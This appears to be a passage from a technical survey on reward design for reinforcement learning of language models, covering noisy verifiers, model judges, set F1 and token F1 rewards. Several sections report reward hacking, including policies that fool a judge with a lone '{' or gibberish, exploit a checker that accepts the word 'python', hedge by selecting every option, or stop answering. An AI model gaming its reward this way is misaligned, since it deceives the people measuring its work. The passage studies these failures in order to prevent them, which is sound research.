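The experiments Gupta and Joshi collect mostly agree with the formula. Lv, Xie and colleagues (a different team from GoLongRL's) flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, which leaves a fifth of the signal. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a standard 500-problem test, compared with 75.9% without flips. With 50% flipped it learned nothing, as expected. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where the formula predicts only slower learning. In experiments on code, Plesner and colleagues found that the pattern of the flips also matters. Reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while reversing every reward in up to 15% of groups lowered them by less than 2. Random errors can also reduce final accuracy when a run has a fixed budget or a KL penalty, because training may end or settle before the policy catches up.

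Results on Qwen models need some caution, because a gain on MATH-500 by a model such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B is weak evidence that a reward works. In another experiment in the survey, that model gained 21.4 points on the test from random rewards and 29.1 points from correct ones. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but some suspect that the Qwen model's training data included the test problems, because it could complete 54.6% of the problems from memory when given the first 60% of each.

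Because the formula is linear, a designer who knows both error rates can replace each reward with (*r̃* − *d*)/(1 − *e* − *d*), whose expected value is the true reward. This correction has no effect in ordinary GRPO, because the advantage formula cancels the constants it subtracts and divides by. Cai and colleagues therefore weight the update directly by the corrected reward, without dividing by the group's standard deviation. They also propose a version that needs only *e*, which they estimate during training by sending a tenth of the rejected answers to a small model judge. Across four models, this version scored 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than the uncorrected rule-based reward on an average of six benchmarks.

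### Errors that the policy can learn

The derivation assumes that the chance of a verifier error depends only on whether the answer is correct. Real verifiers make the same mistake on the same kind of answer every time. Suppose a verifier accepts fractions and rejects decimals, and the policy writes half of its correct answers in each form. The false-negative rate is 50%, the same as if the verifier rejected half of all correct answers at random. But because only fractions earn a reward, the policy soon stops writing decimals, and its reward doubles without any improvement in its mathematics.

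That outcome is fairly harmless, since the policy has only adopted a notation. Gupta and Joshi report stranger cases, including a policy that switched to Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English. Errors do more damage when the policy can earn the reward only by giving a wrong answer, as when the reference answer is wrong. Zhu and Kang replaced correct references with the model's own wrong answers, and average accuracy on five benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. The version of Cai and colleagues' correction that uses only *e* failed on these data, even with the true error rates. Rechecking the references was the only remedy that worked, and it takes expert time or a second solver.

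Systematic false positives are the most dangerous errors because the policy can learn to produce them. For example, a verifier might accept any response containing a certain phrase, which 1% of wrong responses happen to contain. Those responses add only 0.01 to *d*, so the verifier would look excellent in an audit before training. But a response with the phrase always earns 1, while a response without it earns 1 only as often as the policy solves the problem. Using the phrase is therefore the better strategy on every problem the policy sometimes gets wrong. Each update makes the phrase more common, which raises *d*.

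Egashira and colleagues tested this on arithmetic tasks by adding deliberate faults to a correct checker, as Gupta and Joshi describe. With a checker that accepted any response containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a clean checker. A fault triggered by opening with "Certainly" limited accuracy to 64.3%. The policy didn't exploit a fault that worked only half the time, because doing so gained too little over an honest attempt. Using a perfect verifier at every tenth step kept policies learning that would otherwise have stalled, though more slowly, but preventing a collapse required using it at every second step.

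### Correct answers that deserve no credit

A verifier that compares final answers can judge every answer correctly and still reward bad reasoning, most simply when the model guesses and gets lucky. On a yes-or-no question, a random guess has an expected reward of 0.5, so training favours guessing over any line of reasoning that succeeds less than half the time. The usual remedy is to remove such questions, which leaves less training data, or to rewrite them to ask for a number or an expression, which takes some editing. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess is almost never correct.

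Faulty reasoning can also reach the right answer. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, but the same method turns 12/24 into 1/4 when it equals 1/2. Gupta and Joshi count such a response as a false positive if the designer wants to reward valid reasoning, but they don't report how often this happens. One remedy is to train on several versions of each problem with different numbers, so that a bad method usually fails on some of them, though each version needs its own reliable reference answer.

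A process reward model, a network that scores each step of a solution, is a more ambitious remedy. It adds a model call to every rollout and reintroduces a learned score that the policy can exploit. When Agrawal and colleagues used one as the main reward for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71% to 31%. They avoided the problem by using it only when every rollout in a group had failed, but then it can't detect bad steps that lead to a correct answer.

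A response can also contain several answers. Reading only the last box stops the policy from gaining by boxing several guesses, but it rejects a response that gives the right answer and then boxes a side remark. The policy can still put two guesses in one box, such as "2 or 3", which would pass a substring match. Parsing the answer as a set avoids this, because {2, 3} does not equal 2.

### A model judge as a fallback

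Rules rarely accept a wrong answer, so the natural way to recover false negatives is to have a language model check only the answers the rules reject. Huang and colleagues combined Math-Verify with an untuned 1.5-billion-parameter model to train Qwen2.5-7B. The average score on six benchmarks reached 57.3, compared with 55.0 for Math-Verify alone, and training took 25.7% longer. TinyV uses the same arrangement with a 1.5-billion-parameter model built to recognise false negatives. Gupta and Joshi report that it adds 2.6 to 2.8 points and makes each step take 6% longer, and they note that TinyV's false-positive rate is unreported.

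Cai and colleagues' results are less encouraging. They used TinyV as the fallback but applied it to only a random tenth of the rejected answers. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Rules only | Judge only | Rules, then judge | Rules, then judge, with noise correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |
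| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |

The judge alone was worse than the rules for every model, and it left the Llama model worse than before training. The fallback without the noise correction beat the rules for only one of the four models. The sampling may be part of the reason, because if the judge rechecks only a tenth of the rejected answers, two identical correct answers in the same group can receive different rewards. A fallback should probably recheck all rejected answers, as Huang and colleagues' fallback did, or none of them.

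A policy can still exploit the judge when the rules run first, because every wrong answer fails the rules and so reaches the judge. Huang and colleagues saw this after fine-tuning their 1.5-billion-parameter judge for the task. Fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers the judge identified from 49% to 62%, and improved its precision, on a fixed test set of answers that Math-Verify had not accepted. But about 450 steps into training the policy, the reward jumped while the true success rate, which the team estimated with GPT-4o, did not. The policy had learned to output a single character such as "{" or a long stretch of gibberish, which the judge accepted as correct. The run's best benchmark average was 55.6, barely above the rules alone, and its accuracy later collapsed.

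The team then tried 13 kinds of worthless answer on a range of judges. Explanatory text in place of an answer fooled Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B 77.9% of the time, and an empty symbol fooled the untuned judge from the successful run 23.6% of the time. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to discover this flaw, in which case a stronger policy might exploit it. Larger judges were generally harder to fool, but the tricks still worked 12.0% of the time on a 72-billion-parameter mathematics model, compared with 1.2% on a general model of the same size.

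The most resistant judges were the two xVerify models, which give a verdict without writing out their reasoning first. The tricks in the team's main comparison fooled them at most 1.1% of the time. In a full training run with the 3-billion-parameter version, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's estimate throughout. A judge of this kind is the better choice for a fallback, though the gain may be small. Gupta and Joshi report that in a different experiment, xVerify was only 0.8 points better than Math-Verify as a reward, although it was far more accurate as a classifier.

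Developers can also train a judge on the tricks that fool it. When Li, Wu and Liu did this, their judge's average number of false positives per training run fell from 655 to 42. A new search still found phrases that fooled the improved judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time, so developers have to keep searching as the policy changes. The easiest safeguard is to compare the reward with a stronger judge's verdicts on a sample of rollouts, as Huang and colleagues did with 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. The stronger judge can also be wrong. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, single symbols and stock opening phrases fooled GPT-4o 14.6% of the time on average.

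## F1 for questions with several correct options

A question with several correct options allows two kinds of mistake: the model can include a wrong option, which lowers precision, or leave out a correct one, which lowers recall. If P is the set of selected options, G is the set of correct ones and vertical bars denote the number of options in a set, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|P|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|G|}$$

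where P ∩ G contains the options that belong to both sets. Set F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|P \cap G|}{|P| + |G|}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the smaller of the two. If one option out of 16 is correct, selecting all 16 gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.06. The ordinary average would be 0.53, but F1 is 0.12.

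The table shows scores for six answers to a question with options A to D, of which A and C are correct. Exact-set scoring gives 1 only if the set of selected options is identical to the set of correct options. Jaccard similarity divides the number of options in both sets by the number in either.

| Selected | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jaccard | Exact set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
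| A, C, D | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |
| A, B, C, D | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |
| A, B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |
| B, D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Jaccard equals F1/(2 − F1), so the two scores rank answers in the same order, but Jaccard gives less credit to a partly right answer. If A is one of two correct options out of four, both metrics give the same score to choosing A alone as to choosing all four, even though choosing all four doesn't help the user tell which options are correct.

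### Selecting every option

If k of n options are correct, selecting every option earns an F1 of 2k/(n + k). With four options, that is 0.40, 0.67, 0.86 or 1 when one, two, three or four are correct, respectively. The average over all 15 possible non-empty correct sets is 0.67, while a model that picks a non-empty set at random averages 0.49. Under exact-set scoring, selecting every option averages only 0.07, because it is right for one of the 15 sets.

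The policy learns to select every option only if doing so scores higher than the other answers in the group, so weak policies are most at risk. Suppose A and C are correct and one of eight rollouts selects everything, four select one correct and one wrong option, and three select only wrong options. With F1, selecting everything gets the largest GRPO advantage, +1.26, even though it takes no thought. The four half-right answers get +0.63 and the other three get −1.26. Jaccard makes the problem slightly worse by raising the advantage for selecting everything to +1.46. Exact-set scoring gives all eight rollouts zero, so the policy learns nothing from the question.

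The precision part of F1 is still a safeguard against unnecessary selections. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer chemistry questions by calling tools from a pool of 137. When the reward was based only on recall over tool names, extra calls were not penalized, and the F1 of the tool calls was 32.8%, compared with 95.4% under an F1 reward. If the recall-only model found every necessary tool, a score of 32.8% means that only about one call in five was needed.

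Selecting everything is mainly a problem when the list of options is short. *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter model that searches a software project for the files that need changing. If only two files in a 1,000-file project were relevant, selecting every file would earn an F1 of 0.004. Training with an F1 reward raised precision on the SWE-bench Lite benchmark from 48% to 65%, while recall rose by only one point. Adding plausible wrong options to a multiple-choice question gives some of the same protection as a long list of files. With two correct options, going from four options to ten lowers the score for selecting everything from 0.67 to 0.33.

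### Hedging between two options

A capable policy may still select too many options when it is uncertain. Suppose it has correctly narrowed the answer to one of two options, A or B. Naming both guarantees an F1 of 2 × 1/(2 + 1), or 0.67, while naming only the more likely option earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Naming both therefore earns more on average when the more likely option has less than a two-thirds chance of being right. Under Jaccard, naming both earns 0.50, which is never better on average than naming the more likely option, because that option is right at least half the time.

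This is a case of a general result from *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014). If a classifier accurately estimates the probability that each item is positive, it gets the highest F1 by marking as positive every item whose probability is at least half of the best achievable F1. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, this threshold is never above 0.5 and is usually lower. Maximising F1 therefore often means selecting items that are more likely to be wrong than right.

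When the number of correct options, k, is known, a policy that selects c options whose probabilities of being correct add up to S has an expected F1 of 2S/(c + k). Adding an option with probability p changes this to 2(S + p)/(c + 1 + k), which is higher exactly when p is greater than S/(c + k), or half the current expected F1. In the example with A and B, a policy that is 60% sure of A has an expected F1 of 0.60 from naming A alone. B's probability of 0.40 is above the threshold of 0.30, so adding B raises the expected F1.

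Lipton and colleagues also prove that a classifier with no information about a label gets its best expected F1 by marking every item positive, however rare the label is. They see a practical danger in tagging medical articles with 26,853 subject terms, where a system that loses the features predicting a rare term would assign that term frequently if it followed the F1-maximising rule. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) adds that if a score ranks items by probability, some cut-off on that ranking gives the best F-measure. A policy can therefore exploit F1 without accurate probabilities, as long as it ranks the options well and training pushes it to select more of them.

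Jaccard scoring removes the advantage of hedging between two options but not of selecting everything. If all 15 possible correct sets are equally likely, a model with no information still does best by selecting all four options, which scores 0.53 on average.

These results concern the highest expected score, which GRPO does not exactly maximise because it divides by each group's standard deviation. Suppose the policy gives A a 60% chance of being correct and B a 40% chance, and each rollout names either A or both. Naming A scores 0.33 higher when A is correct, and naming both scores 0.67 higher when B is correct. The division makes these two gaps equal, so training favours A, the answer that scores higher more often. GRPO can still reward hedging when some rollouts name only B. If 70% of rollouts name A, 20% name B and 10% name both, the average advantage is +0.23 for naming both and +0.10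 for naming A. GRPO therefore encourages hedging most when the policy's guesses vary between rollouts.

### Remedies and their costs

A stricter rule discourages excess selections, but it also gives more rollouts the same score. The table compares eight rules for questions with four options. The second column gives the score for selecting all four options, averaged over the 15 possible correct sets. For cases where exactly one of two options is correct, the third column gives the probability a policy must assign to one of them before naming it alone has a higher expected score than naming both. The last column gives the share of groups of eight rollouts in which every rollout scores the same, assuming that A and C are correct and the policy selects a non-empty set at random.

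| Reward | Selecting everything | Naming both pays | Groups without a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.67 | Below 67% | Under 0.1% |
| F-beta with β = 0.5 | 0.58 | Below 56% | Under 0.1% |
| Jaccard | 0.53 | Never | Under 0.1% |
| Negative marking | 0.07 | Below 75% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.2 for any correct option, 1 for the exact set | 0.25 | Never | 8% |
| F1 above the select-all score, otherwise 0 | 0 | Never | 17% |
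| Partial credit only without wrong options | 0.07 | Never | 17% |
| Exact set | 0.07 | Never | 58% |

F-beta is a version of F1 with an adjustable weight:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,|P \cap G|}{|P| + \beta^2\,|G|}$$

A β below 1 favours precision, and a β above 1 favours recall. With β = 0.5, the answer A from the worked example earns 0.83 and selecting everything earns 0.56. However, this setting weakens the pressure to find the remaining correct options, since A alone now scores higher than the more complete answer A, C, D, which earns 0.71.

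*Small Agents with Semantic Search* tested the opposite weighting, using β = 2 to favor recall. Recall on SWE-bench Lite was 75.8%, compared with 72.7% for plain F1, but precision fell from 64.8% to 47.0%. Models respond to the weight as the formula suggests, but these results are weak evidence of how much a precision-weighted version would help on short lists.

Negative marking subtracts points for wrong selections. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) uses it to evaluate models on single-answer questions with n options. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1/(n − 1), and abstaining earns 0, so a random guess earns 0 on average. The version in the table extends this to questions with k correct options out of n. It adds 1/k for each correct selection and subtracts 1/(n − k) for each wrong one, so selecting everything earns 0 unless every option is correct. Selecting an option still raises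 the expected score whenever its probability of being correct is above k/n, so the rule encourages more hedging between two options than F1 does.

Heavier penalties stop hedging but can teach a model to give no answer. In *GROOT*, Hashimoto and Raman (2022) trained models to label parts of a text, such as the brand and price in a shopping query. If a model labels the "black" in "black & decker" as a colour, the search may return only black blenders, which is worse than having no label. Their reward is four times precision plus recall, with precision lowered by twice the share of wrong labels. It ranges from −8 for an answer with only wrong labels to +5 for a perfect one. On the question with A and C correct, selecting everything would earn −1 and an empty answer 0. If a question has one correct option, a model has to be about 62% sure before answering has a higher expected reward than leaving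 the answer empty. That suits the search engine, but it would work poorly for training a weak policy, which is rarely so confident.

The simplest compromise is a small fixed credit for partly correct answers. *SRPO* (2025), a report from the Chinese company Kuaishou on training a 32-billion-parameter model for mathematics and code, gives 1 for a correct answer and 0.2 for a partly correct one, such as a reply that selects only one correct option. Anyone copying this rule has to decide whether an answer that includes a wrong option can also count as partly correct. If it can, selecting every option always earns at least 0.2.

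Under GRPO, partial credit is small only if the group also contains a correct answer. In a group with one correct rollout, one partly correct and six wrong, the advantages are +2.59, +0.15 and −0.46. With one partly correct rollout and seven wrong, the partly correct one gets +2.65, the same as if its reward had been 1. The rule also gives the same reward for finding one of five correct options as for finding four. Partial credit doesn't help when every rollout is fully correct, which *SRPO* gives as the typical reason nearly half of its groups had identical rewards.

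Subtracting the score for selecting every option has no effect by itself, because the amount is the same for every rollout on a question and GRPO cancels it. The correction works only if the code also sets negative results to zero. For the question with A and C correct, the code would subtract 0.67 from F1 and divide by 0.33, so that a perfect answer still earns 1. Selecting A, C and D then earns 0.40, but selecting only A earns 0, the same as selecting every option or only wrong ones. The code must also handle questions where every option is correct, because the divisor is then zero. The table leaves these questions out of the average for this rule.

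*SPR-128K* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives partial credit only if the answer contains no wrong option. The model sees four generated pictures of a medicine package and selects those without visual errors. Its reward is the share of the correct pictures it selected, or 0 if it selected any faulty one. This suits an online shop that needs one good picture for a product page. In other tasks, it may teach the model to select too few options. If the model has selected two of three correct options, adding another raises its expected reward only if that option has a more than two-thirds chance of being correct, because a mistake would reduce the reward from two-thirds to 0.

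For short lists, Jaccard is probably the best starting point. It produces as many different scores as F1 and removes the gain from hedging between two options. Adding wrong options to each question would then limit the reward for selecting every option. Once the policy often selects the full correct set, exact-set scoring becomes practical, because most groups will contain both successes and failures. This advice is based on the arithmetic above, not on a comparison of training runs.

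### Edge cases

If any option is correct, an empty selection earns an F1 of 0, the same as an entirely wrong selection, so F1 gives a policy no reason to abstain. If no option is correct and the code treats two empty sets as a perfect match, a rollout that ends before giving an answer could receive full reward. Hu and colleagues avoid this by adding an extra letter, N, for "none of these", which distinguishes a deliberate answer from a missing one.

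*Asking like Socrates* (2025), which trains a model on questions about satellite and aerial images, allows the model to select no options. Its reward gives equal weight to each option, whether it should be selected or rejected. A simple version of this rule is the share of options the model classifies correctly. When most options are wrong, the rule discourages selecting all of them but gives a high reward for selecting none. With one correct option out of six, an empty answer gets five options right and scores 0.83.

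The code should remove duplicate letters before counting matches. If A and C are correct and the code counts matches in a list, the answer "A, A" has two matches and gets a perfect F1 of 2 × 2/(2 + 2) = 1. Dariani and colleagues deliberately keep duplicates in one of their rewards, where a repeated tool call wastes time. Each repeat lengthens the list of calls without adding a match, so it lowers precision.

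Free-form labels create a related problem, because a model can repeat itself in different words. In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a model names emotions in its own words. It learned to produce long lists, because each extra word might match the reference and the metric disregards synonyms, so adding them did not lower the score. *AffectGPT-RL* therefore penalizes answers longer than the reference. One version multiplies the reward by the length of the reference divided by the length of the answer, so a six-word answer gets half the reward if the reference has three words.

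Single-answer questions should keep their binary reward when they share a run with multiple-answer questions. Under F1, naming two options on a single-answer question scores 0.67 if one is right, which would train the policy to hedge where a user expects one choice. The prompt should also state which kind of question it is. Otherwise the policy cannot adapt its answers to the rule that applies and will settle on a compromise that depends on the mix of the two types.

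Some prompts state how many options are correct. If the code gives 0 to any answer with a different number of selections, the policy can't gain by selecting extra options. For the remaining answers, precision, recall and F1 all equal the share of correct options found. But stating the number makes the task easier, since a random guess at two correct options out of four is right one time in six. The policy also isn't trained to decide how many options to select. A dataset can reveal the number by accident if every question has, for example, exactly two correct options.

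### Evidence from benchmarks and training runs

Partial credit changes models' scores much more than their order. Tan, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Local Video Understanding Transfer Across Encounters?*, tested models on EgoGears, a benchmark of questions about videos that people recorded while walking or running. Most of the questions have several correct options. The main metric is exact-set accuracy, and Jaccard gives partial credit. Switching to Jaccard raised scores by a median of 9.2 points on questions about a single video and 18.3 points on questions about several. The models' rankings under the two metrics were almost identical, with a rank correlation of at least 0.98 for both kinds of question.

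This finding concerns evaluation and does not show that the two scores would work equally well as rewards. The exact-set scores on questions about several videos ranged from 9% to 78%, so most models were easy to rank by any sensible measure. Rollouts from one model on one question are harder to tell apart, and exact-set scoring often gives them all zero. EgoGears also gives each model the number of options to select, so the results cannot show whether partial credit would encourage a model to select too many.

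No published experiment appears to train the same model on the same option questions separately with set F1 and exact-set scoring. Hu and colleagues come closest. They report that their reward, which gives partial credit only to answers without a wrong option, outperformed GRPO with an ordinary accuracy reward. But their test counts an answer as correct if it contains at least one correct picture and no incorrect ones, even if it leaves out other correct ones. This favours their reward, which gives credit for such incomplete answers, and the comparison doesn't include F1.

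In *TASE*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared binary and graded rewards on a mixture of tasks about the length and structure of text. A 14-billion-parameter model averaged 11.7% before training, 16.1% with binary rewards and 20.4% with graded ones. Most of the difference between the two rewards came from tasks such as counting words and writing a sentence of a given length, where the average was 17.4% with binary rewards and 25.1% with graded ones. The only task with a set-overlap reward, splitting words and characters into their parts, belongs to the other half of the benchmark, where the averages were 14.8% and 15.7%. That reward also measures only recall, so listing extra parts does not lower it. More direct comparisons of F1 with exact match, such as the one by Jayadas and colleagues, use short written answers.

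## Partial credit against all-or-nothing scoring

Most experiments that compare partial credit with all-or-nothing scoring use questions with short written answers, such as a name, a date or a place. The all-or-nothing reward is usually exact match, and the partial-credit reward is usually token F1. Training with token F1 produced the better model in two of the three direct comparisons, but in the third the policy stopped giving answers.

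### How token F1 works

Token F1 treats an answer as a collection of words. After normalising the answer and the reference, the code counts the words they share:

$$\text{token } F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{shared words}}{\text{words in the answer} + \text{words in the reference}}$$

If a question has several reference answers, the code usually keeps the highest score. Set F1 has the same form as token F1 but counts whole items instead of words, which makes a large difference for names. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the question asks who illustrated an Oz book, the reference is "Lauren McGraw Wagner", and the model answers "Laurel McGraw Wagner". Token F1 is 0.67 because two of the three words match. Set F1 is 0 because it treats the name as one item.

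The table scores other answers to the same question. Substring matching gives 1 to any answer that contains the reference.

| Answer | Exact match | Token F1 | Substring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lauren McGraw Wagner | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lauren McGraw | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| It was Lauren McGraw Wagner | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Laurel McGraw Wagner | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| John Smith or Lauren McGraw Wagner | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
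| Wagner | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Token F1 is never lower than exact match, so the two rewards differ only on answers that exact match rejects. Some of these deserve credit, such as the full sentence in the third row. But token F1 also scores a name with the wrong first name above the correct surname alone. Suppose a GRPO group of five contains "Laurel McGraw Wagner", "Wagner" and three answers that share no word with the reference. Exact match gives all five zero, so the policy learns nothing from the group. Token F1 gives "Laurel McGraw Wagner" an advantage of +1.49, "Wagner" +0.92 and the other three −0.80 each, so the policy does learn, but the update reinforces the wrong name most strongly.

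Dates have the same problem. In tests by Wan and colleagues, "June 16, 1909" earned 0.67 when the reference was "June 16, 1911". Token F1 also ignores word order, and an answer that confused two mathematical groups written with the same symbols earned 1. Some correct answers earned 0, such as "Trojans" for "the Trojan side" and "1,472 kilometres" for "1472 km". These answers also earn 0 under exact match, so replacing it with token F1 does not help with synonyms or number formats.

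Token F1 can also reward hedging within an answer. Suppose a model gets the day and month of a date right but splits its probability between 1909 and 1911 for the year. Writing both years scores 0.86. Writing one year scores 1 if it is right and 0.67 if it is wrong, so writing both has the higher expected score whenever the more likely year has less than a 57% chance of being right.

### Three rewards for a small model

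The most carefully controlled comparison is the search experiment by Jayadas and colleagues, who trained Qwen3.5-0.8B to search Wikipedia using one of three rewards: exact match, token F1, or token F1 with a floor of 0.1 for well-formed answers. They used GRPO with groups of five rollouts. The training questions came from MuSiQue, a dataset in which each question requires linking two to four facts, for example to name the capital of the county that contains a certain town.

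The team ran each reward with three random seeds, which control the order of the questions and the sampling of rollouts. Only the reward and the seed differed across the nine runs. Every ten steps, they tested the model on 51,713 questions from seven benchmarks, six of which supplied no training data. The budget limited the runs to 180, 230 and 312 steps for the three seeds, so the fairest comparison is between the runs' best checkpoints from the first 180 steps. The table gives the average exact-match rate on the seven benchmarks. The untrained model scored 0.092.

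| Training reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean | Mean over full runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.271 | 0.294 |
| Token F1 | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.305 | 0.318 |
| Token F1 with floor | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.307 | 0.315 |

The exact-match reward came last at every seed, even though the test also used exact match. On average, it also came last on token F1 and on the share of answers that contained the reference. If the three rewards were equally good, a reward chosen in advance would have a 3.7% chance of coming last at all three seeds, and the chance that any one of the three would do so is 11%.

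The size of the gap is less certain than the order. Each score comes from the best of about 18 checkpoints, selected on the same questions that the table reports. This inflates every score and may inflate some more than others. Plain token F1 beat exact match by 1.2, 1.9 and 6.9 points at the three seeds, and Jayadas and colleagues consider only the last gap clearly larger than this effect. That gap halved to 3.4 points when the runs continued to 312 steps. By then exact match had reached 0.318 and overtaken token F1 with the floor, at 0.309. Exact match may be slower to learn from, in which case a longer run would favour it more.

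The floor made little difference to accuracy. It gained 0.9 points over plain token F1 at two seeds and lost 1.0 at the third.

### Why exact match fell behind

Jayadas and colleagues suspect that too many groups had no learning signal. Early in training, about 4.5% of answers were exactly right. At that average rate, at least 79% of groups of five contain no exact match. At 21.6%, the peak rate in one of the exact-match runs, about 30% or more of groups still contain none. Token F1 can still give different scores to the answers in many of these groups, based on the words they share with the reference.

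The team did not record how much rewards varied within groups, so they could not test this explanation directly. Exact match produced the smallest gradients at every seed, as the explanation predicts, but other differences between the runs could have the same effect.

In their logs, the runs also differ in how often rollouts finish. At the start of training, 72% to 75% of rollouts gave no valid answer, mostly because they reached the length limit first. Exact match gives zero both to a wrong answer and to no answer, so finishing is rewarded only if the answer is exactly right. With token F1, a finished answer can get partial credit for sharing a single word with the reference. By the end of training, about 1% of rollouts in the token F1 runs reached the limit, with or without the floor, compared with 10%, 14% and 36% in the exact-match runs. This also affected the number of searches per question.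 At seed 44, plain token F1 cut it from 6.6 to 3.4, while exact match ended at 6.2.

The same pattern appeared on questions that need several facts. The exact-match models failed to finish 22.8% of these rollouts, compared with 12.7% for token F1 and 5.0% with the floor. Among rollouts that finished after two searches, the number that worked best for all three rewards, the exact-match models were right 38.6% of the time, compared with 37.8% for token F1 and 34.1% with the floor. The models finished different sets of questions, so these accuracy figures do not prove that training with exact match produces better answers, but they do suggest that its main weakness here was failing to train the model to finish.

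If so, a much simpler reward might have closed the gap. The experiment did not include a run with exact match plus a small credit for any finished answer, which would show whether the model needed partial credit for individual words or only a reward for stopping its search and answering. The training curves cannot show this either, because the three rewards score the same behaviour differently.

### When the policy stops answering

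In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), a different team from TinyV's, found the opposite order with larger models. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B as deep research agents, which search in several rounds before answering. Training lasted 600 steps and used PPO with one rollout per question. The table again gives the average exact-match rate, on the same seven benchmarks as the Qwen3.5-0.8B experiment.

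| Training reward | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 0.288 | 0.391 |
| Exact match | 0.297 | 0.422 |
| Token F1 with penalties | 0.321 | 0.429 |

The exact-match reward beat the plain token F1 reward even when the test metric was token F1, by 2.5 points for the larger model and 0.2 for the smaller one. In the token F1 runs, the overall score dropped sharply as the policy answered fewer questions. Accuracy on the questions it still answered stayed fairly stable, so the drop came from unanswered questions rather than worse answers.

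Xu and colleagues attribute this to missing and wrong answers both earning zero, which lets the policy skip answering without losing reward. This explanation is incomplete, because exact match also gives both cases zero and it trained stably in the same setting. Token F1 often gives a wrong answer some credit, so it should discourage missing answers more than exact match does.

Their experiments with prompts also suggest that the reward is not the only cause of collapse. With exact match and a prompt that required written reasoning after every search, training also collapsed. In one late example, the policy had found a date but kept repeating it in its reasoning and never answered. The reward comparison used a shorter prompt that did not ask for written reasoning. With that prompt, exact match trained stably under PPO but frequently collapsed under GRPO.

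To fix the token F1 runs, the team subtracted 0.1 from the reward if the rollout contained no search and another 0.1 if it contained no answer. Giving no answer then scored lower than giving a wrong one, the runs no longer collapsed, and token F1 overtook exact match. But the team did not report results for exact match with the same penalties. The improvement therefore shows that the penalties helped token F1, but not whether partial credit for words has any benefit when both rewards include the penalties.

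Because GRPO removes differences in reward scale, even a tiny penalty would strongly discourage a rollout that gives no answer when the other rollouts in its group give wrong answers and earn zero. This is probably desirable, since a wrong answer at least gives the scorer something to compare. A penalty for not searching is riskier, because it also applies to questions that the model can answer from memory.

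Plain token F1 does not always cause a collapse. Jayadas and colleagues saw no collapse at 0.8 billion parameters, with or without the floor. Wan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter agent with token F1 and GRPO for 320 steps and did not report one.

Other search agents combine token F1 with explicit rewards for format. According to *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of such systems, DeepResearcher adds a binary format reward. R1-Searcher first trains the model only on format and using the search tool, then adds F1 in a second stage. These additions may protect against silence, although the results at 0.8 billion parameters show that a run can avoid silence without them. Jayadas and colleagues report that when R1-Searcher's developers compared the two answer rewards directly in a 7-billion-parameter model, token F1 beat exact match, but the test used only one seed.

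Model size does not explain the conflicting results, because both rankings of the rewards occur at 7 billion parameters. The training algorithm may explain part of the disagreement. PPO with one rollout per question has no groups in which every rollout can get the same score, so token F1 loses the advantage it may have had under GRPO. No experiment has tested this by varying the algorithm and the reward separately.

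### When the answer includes an explanation

Partial credit did much worse in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025), in which Su, Yu and colleagues used three algorithms to train Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics and on university exam questions from many subjects. The mathematics reference answers were long, averaging 34 to 54 words depending on the school level, and often included explanations. The binary reward gave 1 if the model's answer contained the reference. The graded reward, called "soft" in the paper, was Jaccard similarity. The table shows the percentage of final answers that a 72-billion-parameter model judged correct.

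| Algorithm | Mathematics, binary | Mathematics, Jaccard | Many subjects, binary | Many subjects, Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 57.2 | 41.7 | 24.2 | 20.3 |
| REINFORCE++ | 56.5 | 46.2 | 25.0 | 21.4 |
| RLOO | 58.5 | 44.6 | 26.3 | 16.6 |

The untrained model scored 43.4% on mathematics and 15.0% on the other questions, so training with Jaccard added little in mathematics and in one case made the model worse.

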